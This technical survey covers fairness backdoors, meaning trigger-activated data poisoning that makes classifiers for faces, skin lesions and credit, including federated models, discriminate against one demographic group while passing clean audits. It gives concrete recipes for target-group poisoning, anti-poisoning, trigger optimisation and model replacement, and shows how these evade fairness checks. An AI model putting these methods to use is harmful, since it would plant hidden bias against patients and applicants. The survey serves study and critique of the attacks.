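# Backdoor attacks that make classifiers discriminate only when a trigger is present

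## Backdoors, group fairness and how the two combine

A fairness backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that makes the model discriminate against one demographic group, but only when a chosen pattern appears in the input. On all other inputs, the model is about as accurate and as fair as an untampered one. The attack combines two lines of research that began separately. One is security work on backdoors in neural networks, which builds on a 2017 paper. The other is the study of group fairness, which compares a model's decisions across groups that differ in gender, race, age or a similar attribute. Researchers first tried the combination in 2022 and have since built such attacks for image classifiers, text classifiers and models that take images and text together.

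### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this through layers of arithmetic, using constants called weights. A training algorithm uses a training set of examples with correct labels to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a validation or test set of examples not used in training.

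Data poisoning is tampering with the training set. The training algorithm cannot check the labels against anything else, so anyone who can add or relabel examples can influence what the network learns. One possible result is a backdoor, or trojan, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A clean input has no trigger, and a triggered input is the same input with the trigger added.

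The prototype for these attacks is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put backdoors in image classifiers. In its scenario, a user pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. Gu and colleagues first attacked a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies whatever label the attacker wanted, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. The corner is dark in every original image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They did not change the network's architecture, though some runs needed different training settings.

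In one series of experiments, Gu and colleagues added the one-pixel trigger to copies of one digit and labelled them as another digit, for all 90 possible pairs. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an untampered network, which was right 99.5% of the time. On triggered images, the network gave the attacker's label in at least 99.9% of cases. In networks that shifted every triggered digit up by one, they found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger and apparently to nothing else. The network had learned a separate rule for triggered images, which a validation set of clean images does not test.

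They then attacked a classifier of American traffic signs, using stickers the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The backdoored network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and it made the same mistake on a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow note on it. On clean images, the network trained with a yellow square as the trigger had an average accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered network. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked only the average would have seen a loss of about three points and missed a loss of twelve in one class. Averages can also hide a loss of accuracy for one group of people, which is the reason for measuring each group separately.

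### Measuring fairness between groups

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses lending, the usual example in the fairness literature, throughout. Here, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay the loan, Ŷ = 1 means the decision is to approve it, and A is the applicant's group, either t (the target group, which the attacker wants the model to fail) or n (the non-target group, everyone else). Deleting the group from the data does not help, because other features often reveal it. An attacker can use this too, since a network can infer group membership from a face or a sentence when no field in the input states it.

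The papers on fairness backdoors mostly report the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = |P(Ŷ = Y | A = t) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = n)|

The accuracy gap between groups does not depend on which kind of mistake a classifier makes. For example, the gap is zero for a lender that wrongly refuses 10% of applicants from one group and wrongly approves 10% of applicants from the other.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, looks only at how often each group gets the good outcome:

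demographic parity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = t) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = n)|

This measure does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, provided the percentages match. A perfect predictor also fails it whenever the groups repay at different rates.

Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people who deserve the good outcome:

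equal opportunity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = t, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = n, Y = 1)|

Equal opportunity ignores applicants who would default, so a lender can satisfy it while approving bad risks from only one group. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal approval rates among defaulters.

Papers on fairness attacks use metric names inconsistently. EOD stands for the equal opportunity difference in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020), but in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) it stands for the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gap among repayers and the gap among defaulters. *Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022), the first fairness backdoor, reports demographic parity, but its printed formula compares how often the prediction equals y in each group. Because the paper describes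 y as the ground truth, the formula, read literally, gives the accuracy gap.

### Measuring the attack

Backdoor research has its own yardstick, the attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class, meaning the label the attacker wants. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *TrojFair*, split this rate by group and added two accuracy gaps, one for clean and one for triggered inputs. Let f be the poisoned model, x an input with true label y, x ⊕ τ the same input with trigger τ added, and y* the target class. Then:

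- T-ASR = P(f(x ⊕ τ) = y* | A = t), the success rate in the target group
- NT-ASR = P(f(x ⊕ τ) = y* | A = n), the success rate in the non-target group
- clean gap = |P(f(x) = y | A = t) − P(f(x) = y | A = n)|
- triggered gap = |P(f(x ⊕ τ) = y | A = t) − P(f(x ⊕ τ) = y | A = n)|

The papers write CBias for the clean gap and PBias for the triggered gap.

In an invented example, a loan model assesses 100 qualified applicants from each of two groups. The trigger is an odd phrase in the free-text part of the form, and the target class is "refuse". Without the phrase, the model approves 90 applicants in each group. With it, the model approves 88 in the non-target group and 5 in the target group. Because every applicant is qualified, accuracy equals the approval rate. The clean gap is therefore |90 − 90| = 0 points, and the triggered gap is |5 − 88| = 83 points. T-ASR is 95% and NT-ASR is 12%. The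 trigger doesn't account for all the refusals in either rate, because the model already refused 10 applicants in each group without it.

Suppose each group also contains 100 unqualified applicants, all of whom the model correctly refuses with or without the phrase. Accuracy on triggered inputs is now 105 out of 200 in the target group and 188 out of 200 in the non-target group, so the triggered gap shrinks to 41.5 points. The equal opportunity difference on triggered inputs is still 83 points, since it counts only qualified applicants. NT-ASR rises from 12% to 56%, although the trigger affects the non-target group no more than before. The formula, as Zheng and colleagues print it, includes the whole group, so it counts the unqualified applicants, for whom the target class is the correct answer. Attack success rates and triggered gaps from different datasets are therefore hard to compare without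 knowing how common the target class is.

The next table compares the group-conditional trigger with the two older attacks, using the same 100 qualified applicants per group. A group-conditional trigger changes the output for the target group and has little effect on everyone else. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Approved without trigger (target / non-target) | Approved with trigger (target / non-target) | Clean gap | Triggered gap |
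|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary backdoor | 90 / 90 | 5 / 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary fairness poisoning | 60 / 90 | 60 / 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Group-conditional backdoor | 90 / 90 | 5 / 88 | 0 | 83 |

### Why an ordinary backdoor does not discriminate

An ordinary backdoor affects all groups alike because nothing in its training refers to groups. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, write its objective as the sum of two terms, both averaged over the whole population. The first rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second rewards the attacker's answer on triggered inputs.

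Measurements are consistent with this. Zheng and colleagues planted a backdoor of this kind in ResNet-18, a widely used image network, which they trained to sort faces from the FairFace dataset into five age bands. The target class was the youngest band, 0 to 9 years, and the target group was women. With the trigger present, the network put 99.92% of women and 99.67% of the rest in the youngest band. The accuracy gap between the groups was then 0.95 points, compared with 0.96 points for an unpoisoned network on clean photographs. The gap is small because the backdoored network fails both groups about equally. Once it labels nearly everybody "0 to 9", its accuracy in each group drops to roughly the share of people who really are that young. Text classifiers behave the same way. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) reports an accuracy difference between groups of under 0.2% for a conventional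 backdoor in RoBERTa, a language model used there to recognise toxic comments.

### Why ordinary fairness poisoning is visible

Attacks on fairness that use no trigger aim to make the model discriminate all the time, so anyone who measures the discrimination can find it. The attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a classifier on the training set plus a poisoned example. The outer problem is to adjust that example by gradient ascent to maximise a loss on clean validation samples. This loss grows as the model rejects more of the disadvantaged group and accepts more of the advantaged group, so the attack succeeds only by producing bias on clean data.

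Mehrabi and colleagues offered a simpler method, the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a real example and places poisoned points near it that belong to the same group but have the opposite label. Points near rejected members of the advantaged group get favourable labels, and points near accepted members of the disadvantaged group get unfavourable ones. This shifts the decision boundary between accept and reject. These researchers, too, measured the damage on ordinary test data.

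Chan and Tong recently measured how conspicuous the result can be. Their attack finds people whose predicted outcome differs from the one assigned to their group, adds copies of their records to the training set with the assigned outcome as the label, and repeats. They prove that, under certain conditions, enough poisoned examples make naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, decide by group membership alone. They also tested logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, on a German credit dataset with gender as the group, adding as many poisoned examples as there were originals. The demographic parity difference rose by 0.782 and the equalized odds difference by 0.828, where both have a maximum of 1. Accuracy fell by 0.235.

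At this dose, the attack is less stealthy than they suggest. They describe it as stealthy as long as nobody monitors fairness for the group in question, but a credit model that loses more than 23 points of accuracy would probably fail an ordinary quality check before anyone asked about gender. Smaller doses do less damage to both accuracy and fairness, but the attack remains exposed to detection at any dose because the model's everyday behaviour is biased.

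### The three conditions

A fairness backdoor has to avoid both weaknesses, which gives three conditions.

1. The model is accurate on clean inputs. Otherwise the user rejects it, as in the scenario of Gu and colleagues.
2. The model is no less fair on clean inputs than an unpoisoned model. Otherwise a routine comparison between groups exposes it.
3. The model is unfair on triggered inputs, with a large triggered gap that comes from failures in the target group while the non-target group gets nearly the same service as before.

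Furth and colleagues had already described a similar goal for the attacker, in which the model becomes less fair when the trigger is present, behaves normally when it is absent, and loses little accuracy.

Condition 2 compares the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, rather than asking for a clean gap close to zero as Luo and Shu do, because unpoisoned models often have large gaps too. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs in the ISIC collection, with patients under 20 as the target group. The unpoisoned network had an accuracy gap of 13.13 points between those patients and the others, and the poisoned one had a clean gap of 13.73. An auditor with a fixed limit of, say, five points would reject both, while an auditor who compared the two would find a difference of only 0.6 points.

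Luo and Shu also give the most explicit formula for the attack. They keep the term of the ordinary backdoor objective that rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and split the term for triggered inputs by group. On triggered inputs, the objective rewards the correct answer for the non-target group and the attacker's answer for the target group. The clean term corresponds to condition 1 and the split to condition 3.

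No term corresponds to condition 2. The clean term averages over everyone, so with two equal groups, an average accuracy of 90% could mean 90% in each group or 80% in one and 100% in the other. Zheng and colleagues' formula for what they call utility likewise contains only overall accuracy, although they write that a high value keeps the model accurate and fair on clean inputs. Each experiment therefore has to demonstrate fairness on clean inputs by reporting the clean gap alongside that of an unpoisoned model.

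Condition 3 makes the learning task harder than the one in *BadNets*. Instead of giving the attacker's label to every stamped digit, the network must learn to give it only when the trigger and the group occur together, and in a photograph or a written comment it must infer the group itself. Attackers usually teach the combination by relabeling triggered training examples from the target group and leaving the true labels on triggered examples from everyone else.

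## Un-Fair Trojan: the first attempt, in federated learning

Furth and colleagues presented Un-Fair Trojan at a conference on software-defined systems in 2022 and published it again as a handbook chapter, *Unfair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2025). According to both abstracts, the attack raises a model's demographic parity difference by up to 30% without significantly reducing accuracy. The attacker helps train a model shared by several parties, such as a loan model built jointly by bank branches, and wants it to favour the attacker's own demographic group.

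The experiments support less than the abstracts suggest. The trigger made a face classifier less fair only when the attacker could overwrite the whole shared model, and Un-Fair Trojan reports no separate fairness figures with and without the trigger.

### Two ways into a shared model

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many participants, called clients, without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains a copy on its own data and returns the new weights, which the server averages into the next shared model. If m clients take part in a round and client i returns the weights θᵢ, the averaging rule in Furth and colleagues is:

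new shared model = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ) / m

The server never sees the clients' data, so a malicious client can freely poison its own training set. However, the server averages all clients' weights, which dilutes the effect. In the "naive" approach, the attacker controls a share of the clients, trains them on poisoned data and submits their weights as usual. If 2 of 20 clients are malicious, their weights make up a tenth of the average, and the other 18 counteract the poisoning in every round.

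Model replacement avoids the dilution. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced the method. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and then works out what to submit so that the average comes out as X. In the version that Furth and colleagues use, this is:

submission = mX − (sum of the other m − 1 clients' weights)

When the server adds up the weights, those of the other clients cancel, which leaves mX / m = X. The attacker must know the other clients' weights, how many clients take part and how the server combines them. Furth and colleagues concede that an attacker could not obtain these weights in a real federated system, and they treat model replacement as the attacker's best case. Zheng and colleagues later criticised the attack for relying on this access.

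The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed less information. Late in training, the honest clients' changes to the model tend to cancel out, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero and scale up the malicious change. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 100 participants, 10 of whom took part in each round. A single malicious submission immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, though it then gradually fell. An attacker with 1% of the participants did as well as a naive attacker with 20%. When the trigger was a pixel pattern, the naive approach failed completely. Even so, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as less realistic than poisoning the model slowly over many rounds.

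Exact replacement turns the shared model into X, so the honest clients contribute nothing to the result. An experiment with this method therefore measures what a single poisoned network can learn. Only the naive approach tests whether a fairness backdoor survives averaging.

### Labels that follow the group

The attacker's client adds the trigger to training images and sets their labels equal to the sensitive attribute. If the attribute is gender, coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, the client labels every triggered image of a woman 0 and every triggered image of a man 1, regardless of the correct label. A network that learns this rule predicts gender instead of doing its task when the trigger is present.

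The next table compares this rule with an ordinary backdoor and with the labelling that most later attacks use. Its figures are invented for a case in which half of each group truly belongs in class 1, the target group has the code 0 and the backdoor always works.

| Rule for triggered inputs | Put in class 1 (target / non-target) | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy (target / non-target) | Accuracy gap |
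|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to class 0 | 0% / 0% | 0 | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| Target group to class 0, correct labels for the rest | 0% / 50% | 0.5 | 50% / 100% | 0.5 |
| Label equals group | 0% / 100% | 1 | 50% / 50% | 0 |

Making the label equal to the group gives the largest possible demographic parity difference, because group membership alone decides the outcome. It also wrongly assigns half of the non-target group to class 1. If class 1 is a loan approval, the attacker's own group benefits, which fits the motive Furth and colleagues describe. However, the trigger is not group-conditional.

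The last column matters because the paper's printed formula for demographic parity, read literally, gives the accuracy gap. That formula would give a perfect attack a score of zero in this example, and |p + q − 1| in general, where p and q are the shares of the two groups that truly belong in class 1. The paper does not make clear which quantity it reports.

Un-Fair Trojan also describes its rule in different ways. According to the introduction, the model only has to learn to predict a single class when the trigger is present. Taken literally, that is the rule in the first row of the table, which does not discriminate. The paper's algorithm for poisoning without a trigger overwrites the sensitive attribute with the label, rather than the label with the attribute. This is possible with loan applicants' records but not with photographs, where the attribute is part of a person's appearance.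 In the methods section, the labels of triggered images change to match the attribute.

### The CelebA experiment

Furth and colleagues tested the trigger on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The federated system had 20 clients, and each made one training pass over its data per round. The trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel box in the upper left corner of a 224-by-224 image, covering about 0.2% of its area. The attack targeted one of the 40 labels, but Furth and colleagues do not say which. They call the network a modified version of "ImageNetV2", which is the name of a test set, so the architecture is also uncertain.

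They attacked gender and age in separate runs. For comparison, they also poisoned labels without a trigger, a method they call label flipping.

| Attack | Parity difference, gender | Parity difference, age | Mean accuracy (gender run / age run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Trigger, model replacement | 0.400 | 0.615 | 0.809 / 0.809 |
| Label flipping, model replacement | 0.243 | 0.673 | 0.811 / 0.810 |
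| Trigger, 10% of clients | 0.227 | 0.514 | 0.758 / 0.768 |
| Trigger, 20% of clients | 0.227 | 0.514 | 0.770 / 0.715 |

With model replacement, the trigger raised the parity difference by 16.9 percentage points for gender (a relative increase of 73%) and 11.0 points for age (22%). Neither the point increases nor the relative ones match the "up to 30%" in the abstract or the "over 30%" in the introduction. Un-Fair Trojan reports changes in fairness as relative percentages and changes in accuracy as percentage points throughout, which makes the trade-off look better for the attacker than it was. For gender, it compares a 73% gain with an accuracy loss of about 1%, but in percentage points, the parity difference rose by 16.9 and accuracy fell by 1.3.

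The accuracy figure also does not show that the model still predicted the attacked label well, because it averages accuracy over all 40 labels. The table reports a fall of 1.3 points, which is how far the mean would fall if the attacked label alone lost 52 points. Furth and colleagues attribute the small loss to this averaging.

The network also didn't fully learn the rule. If the metric was standard demographic parity, measured on triggered photographs, a network that always followed the rule would have scored 1. The trigger closed only about 22% of the gap between the unattacked model's score and 1, for both gender and age. For age, label flipping without a trigger had a larger effect.

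The naive approach had almost no effect on fairness. When the attacker controlled 10% or 20% of the clients, the parity difference fell by 0.4 points for gender and rose by 0.9 points for age. Accuracy dropped by 5 to 11 points, which made the attack easier to notice than model replacement.

The parity difference is exactly 0.227 for gender and 0.514 for age in all the naive CelebA runs, including those with label flipping, although accuracy ranges from 0.715 to 0.787. Separately trained networks would normally differ at least in the third decimal. Each network may have given the same answer to the attacked label for every photograph. The standard demographic parity difference would then be zero, but the printed formula would give the difference between the groups in how often that answer is correct, which is the same for every such network. The paper does not discuss the repeated values,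 so this is a guess. If it is right, the networks in the naive runs did not learn the label at all, and those runs provide little evidence about whether averaging removes a fairness backdoor.

### Whether the bias was hidden

Furth and colleagues intend the attacked model to behave normally without the trigger. Testing this requires at least two fairness figures per model, one for clean photographs and one for triggered ones. They report only one per model, do not state which inputs it describes, and give no attack success rate.

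The results of "Un-Fair Trojan" do not establish that the bias was hidden. The paper's introduction mentions the rise in unfairness "when we activate our attack", so the figures probably come from triggered photographs. In that case, the experiment found more unfairness with the trigger present than in an unattacked model, but did not measure fairness on clean photographs. If the figures come from clean photographs instead, the model discriminated openly, and the attack was ordinary fairness poisoning.

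Another reason to doubt that clean photographs were unaffected is that celebrity photographs have backgrounds of all colours, unlike MNIST digits, which have dark corners. Furth and colleagues warn that a clean image may therefore contain the trigger by chance and activate the backdoor. A background of similar colour can also hide the box. They write that this did not seem to affect the attack much, but they give no separate results for clean inputs, so readers cannot check.

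Un-Fair Trojan also argues that a standard server would not notice label flipping with model replacement, because accuracy barely falls and the server probably does not look for unusually large updates. But model replacement depends on large updates. If all 20 clients take part and the honest ones hardly change the model, the attacker's submission is about 20 times as far from the current shared model as X is.

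In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) had already tested a simple countermeasure that shrinks any update above a fixed size. Their backdoor made a digit classifier label 7s by selected writers as 1s, and one of the 30 clients in each round was malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of performance on the main task, even though the attacker knew the limit and trained within it.

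The defence is not always available. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server. They also trained backdoored models with a penalty for looking unusual, which helped the models evade detectors. Whether the server can detect an attack therefore depends on the system. Furth and colleagues assumed that it could not, and did not test that assumption.

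### Later attacks without a trigger

Later researchers studied fairness attacks in federated learning mostly without triggers and paid little attention to Un-Fair Trojan. *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023) cites it as an attack on centralised models. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier attack on fairness in federated learning.

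Their 2025 attack removes the main practical obstacle to exact model replacement, which is the need to know the other clients' weights. The attacker estimates the average of those weights by training a model on similar data. They tested the attack on census records, with one malicious client out of ten and women as the targeted group. The accuracy gap grew by 53 points, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%. Two defences that discard outlying models or weights kept the change in the gap below 2 points. A third, which limits the size of updates and adds a little noise, did nothing to stop a similar attack on CIFAR-10, so Sun and colleagues' success with size limits may not carry over to fairness attacks.

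An attacker may not need to overwrite the model. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a malicious client minimises its ordinary loss minus a multiple of an unfairness measure, so training rewards both accuracy and discrimination. On Adult, a dataset of census records, one such client raised the standard demographic parity difference from 0.371 to 0.443 under plain averaging, and two raised it to 0.498. Accuracy did not fall. When Furth and colleagues used the naive approach with label flipping on the same dataset, 10% of the clients raised the difference for gender only from 0.236 to 0.252. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that rewarding unfairness directly has more effect after averaging than relabelling data does.

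All this bias is present on ordinary inputs, so a server can try to measure it. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) gives each client less weight in the average the larger its equal opportunity difference is on its own data. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, this cut the weight of a malicious client that stayed close to normal accuracy by 41% to 54%, compared with a control that weighted all clients equally. The method assumes that clients report their scores honestly. A client with a true fairness backdoor could report honestly and still keep its influence, because its model would score well on any data without the trigger.

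## TrojFair: how poisoned images teach a classifier to single out a group

TrojFair, which Zheng and colleagues published in December 2023, needs access only to training data, whereas Un-Fair Trojan depended on overwriting a whole shared model. The attacker knows part of a dataset, alters a small share of the data and passes the dataset on. The victims then train their own model on it, with an architecture and settings that the attacker neither knows nor controls. In the paper's running example, the data are photographs of skin conditions, and the attacker wants patients with dark skin to receive more false diagnoses of malignant disease.

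Zheng and colleagues take the weak results of Un-Fair Trojan as evidence that adding triggers to the target group alone is not enough. Their own experiments support this, but it does not fit Un-Fair Trojan, whose methods section says the attacker added triggers to both groups and relabelled both, whereas TrojFair relabels only one.

### The three steps

1. **Target-group poisoning.** The attacker picks a random share γ of the target group's training images, adds the trigger and changes the labels to the target class.
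2. **Anti-poisoning.** The attacker picks the same share γ of the non-target group's training images and adds the same trigger, but keeps the true labels.
3. **Trigger optimisation.** The attacker trains a network of their own on the poisoned data, adjusts the trigger until it works better on that network, and repeats the first two steps with the improved trigger.

The altered images replace the originals, so the dataset stays the same size. Since γ is the share of each group's images that get the trigger, it is also the share of the whole training set that has it.

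### Why relabelling one group is not enough

Suppose a network learns to sort faces by age from a training set of 1,000 female and 1,000 male faces. Female faces are the target group, "0 to 9 years" is the target class, and γ is 15%. In each group, 14% of the faces really show children under 10. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports about the same share in FairFace, the face dataset that Zheng and colleagues used.

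After target-group poisoning, 150 female faces carry the trigger and the label "0 to 9", which is false for 129 of them. No male face carries the trigger, so the network has no example of how to label one that does. Anti-poisoning adds the trigger to 150 male faces, 129 of which have a true label other than "0 to 9". The next table counts the training images that each of three possible rules would get wrong, assuming the network labels all images without the trigger correctly.

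| Rule for images with the trigger | Errors after target-group poisoning | Errors after anti-poisoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the trigger | 129 | 129 |
| Trigger means "0 to 9" | 0 | 129 |
| Trigger on a female face means "0 to 9" | 0 | 0 |

After the first step, two rules fit the data perfectly: assign every face with the trigger to the target class, or assign only female faces with the trigger to it. Nothing in the data favors the second rule, and the first is easier to learn because the trigger looks the same in every image, while the signs of gender vary from face to face. A network trained on this data therefore sends nearly everyone with the trigger to the target class. The 129 male faces that have the trigger but are not labeled as the target class change this, because only the second rule then fits all the data.

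The principle predates TrojFair. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that a trigger added to traffic signs of a single class also made the classifier assign more than half of all signs to the attacker's target class. They used correctly labelled triggered images to confine this effect to signs of the original class.

Anti-poisoning weakens the connection between the trigger and the target class, according to Xue and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of TrojFair. In the example, all 150 triggered training images had the label "0 to 9" after the first step, but only 171 of 300 had it after the second. Anti-poisoning also makes the attack depend on how well the network infers the group, so the attack may fail on a female face that the network mistakes for male.

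Some errors of this kind are hard to avoid. A model that AlDahoul and colleagues trained specifically to recognise gender in FairFace was right 95.8% of the time. To label the dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, asked three crowd workers about each photograph and accepted an answer when at least two agreed. A trigger that depends on gender in this dataset therefore depends on gender as crowd workers perceived it.

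### Optimising the trigger on a surrogate model

The third step tries to recover the lost strength. The attacker cannot compute how the victim's network responds to a change in the trigger, so they use a surrogate, a network of their own that stands in for it. Let f be the surrogate with weights w, L the loss, y the true label and y* the target class. The trigger τ consists of a mask m, which determines where it appears, and a pattern. The attacker then solves two nested problems:

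- **Outer problem:** choose τ to minimise Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ; w*), y*) over the poisoned target-group images, plus Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ; w*), y) over the anti-poisoned non-target-group images, plus λ‖m‖.
- **Inner problem:** w* is the set of weights w that minimises Σ L(f(x; w), label) over the whole poisoned training set.

The inner problem is ordinary training, which starts with a handmade trigger. In the outer problem, the first sum is small when the trigger makes the model classify images of the target group as the target class, and the second is small when the model still classifies images of everyone else correctly. The last term penalises large masks. Zheng and colleagues set λ to 0 for a small patch, because its size needs no further limit, and to 1 for a pattern blended into the whole image.

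TrojFair's outer loss measures only what happens when the trigger is present, unlike the outer loss in the attack by Solans and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues write that the optimisation also improves accuracy on clean images, but those images appear only in the inner problem.

### What each step added on FairFace

Zheng and colleagues tested the steps one at a time on FairFace, with ResNet-18 as both the surrogate and the victim. They used the target group and class from the example above. An unpoisoned network had an accuracy of 71.74% and a gap of just under one point.

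| Attack | T-ASR | NT-ASR | Triggered gap (points) | Clean gap (points) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-group poisoning | 99.62% | 98.88% | 1.22 | 1.97 | 71.65% |
| With anti-poisoning | 90.38% | 35.34% | 38.69 | 1.41 | 70.75% |
| With an optimised trigger as well | 97.13% | 22.06% | 49.63 | 0.99 | 71.62% |

The first row matches the counting example's prediction almost exactly. The attacker relabelled only female faces, but the network still put 98.88% of triggered male faces in the youngest band. Zheng and colleagues attribute this poor result to limited incorporation of the trigger into the target group, which is hard to reconcile with the attack's 99.62% success rate in that group. A better explanation is that no training example contradicted the link between the trigger and the youngest band. Their next experiment supports this, since anti-poisoning cut the success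 rate among male faces by 63.54 points.

Anti-poisoning also accounts for most of the final triggered gap. It added 37.47 points, compared with 10.94 for the optimised trigger. But optimisation restored most of the strength lost in the target group and made the trigger more selective.

### Skin images and vision transformers

The full attack also worked on two collections of skin images and on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that uses attention to relate distant parts of an image. In Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 clinical photographs, the target group was patients with the two darkest of six skin types, and the target class was malignant skin conditions. In ISIC, the target group was patients under 20, and the target class was squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

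Each arrow in the table goes from the unpoisoned network's result to the poisoned network's. Figures are percentages, except the gaps, which are in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | T-ASR | NT-ASR | Triggered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ResNet-18 | 71.74 → 71.62 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 97.13 | 22.06 | 49.63 |
| FairFace, ViT | 72.56 → 71.46 | 1.06 → 1.28 | 97.55 | 13.48 | 59.23 |
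| Fitzpatrick17k, ResNet-18 | 80.43 → 79.94 | 4.99 → 4.53 | 93.56 | 12.35 | 57.58 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, ViT | 78.32 → 78.14 | 4.75 → 6.74 | 92.48 | 14.17 | 54.15 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 86.79 → 86.37 | 13.13 → 13.73 | 88.90 | 4.28 | 65.70 |
| ISIC, ViT | 87.29 → 87.01 | 12.92 → 12.54 | 88.77 | 3.55 | 65.74 |

Poisoning lowers clean accuracy by 0.43 points on average and by at most 1.1. Most of the poisoned networks are also about as fair on clean inputs as the unpoisoned ones, though on ISIC both have a large gap. In five of the six cases, the clean gap fell or rose by no more than 0.6 points. In the sixth, the vision transformer on Fitzpatrick17k, it rose by 1.99 points. Each figure is an average of five runs, reported without a measure of spread, so it is unclear whether that increase is noise.

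The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which group had the lower accuracy. If the ISIC ResNet-18 was already less accurate for patients under 20 without the trigger, the trigger widened the gap by 52 points. If it was more accurate for them, the trigger reversed the gap, a change of 79 points. Zheng and colleagues report only the difference, not the separate accuracy for each group that would show which case is correct.

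Zheng and colleagues describe their ISIC skin set as 33,126 images of eight conditions, which matches no single release. The 2020 release has 33,126 images, but *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020) describes them as melanomas and benign lesions that resemble melanomas, with no squamous cell carcinoma. The 2019 release does have eight diagnoses, and 2.5% of its 25,331 training images show squamous cell carcinoma, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022). The reported accuracy also points to 2019, because only 584 images in the 2020 release show melanomas, so a classifier that called every lesion benign would have been right 98% of the time.

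Fitzpatrick17k contains many near-duplicates and inconsistent skin-type labels. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used an independent audit to filter the dataset and kept 11,394 of the 16,577 images. Zheng and colleagues do not mention filtering the dataset. If near-duplicates of training images ended up in their test set, accuracy and attack success rates would probably be lower on new patients.

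### Reading the triggered gap

On FairFace, the success rates of the final ResNet-18 attack differ by 75.07 points, but the triggered gap is only 49.63. To see where the other 25 points went, divide each group's triggered images by the network's answer. Let C be the share that truly belongs in the target class and lands there, and E the share that wrongly lands in any other class. Then, for each group:

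accuracy on triggered inputs = 100% − attack success rate + C − E

Subtracting the target group (t) from the non-target group (n) gives:

triggered gap = (T-ASR − NT-ASR) − (Cₜ − Cₙ) − (Eₙ − Eₜ)

C stands for the real children, who count as both attack successes and correct answers. This happens in both groups, so they largely cancel out. Most of the difference comes from E, the ordinary mistakes. An unpoisoned network gets the age band wrong for 28% of faces, for example by placing a 35-year-old among the 10- to 29-year-olds. Such mistakes remain common for triggered male faces. They can make up at most 2.87% of triggered female faces, because the network places the rest in the youngest band. When the trigger moves a woman into that band and the network would have got her age wrong anyway, the success rate rises but accuracy stays the same.

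Real children in the test set matter more when NT-ASR is considered on its own. AlDahoul and colleagues count 1,555 children under 10 among the 10,954 faces in FairFace's standard test set, or 14.2%. If Zheng and colleagues used that test set and the share is similar for both genders, a perfect classifier would have an NT-ASR of about 14%. The ResNet-18 attack's spillover onto male faces would then be closer to 8 points than to 22, and the vision transformer, with an NT-ASR of 13.48%, would show hardly any.

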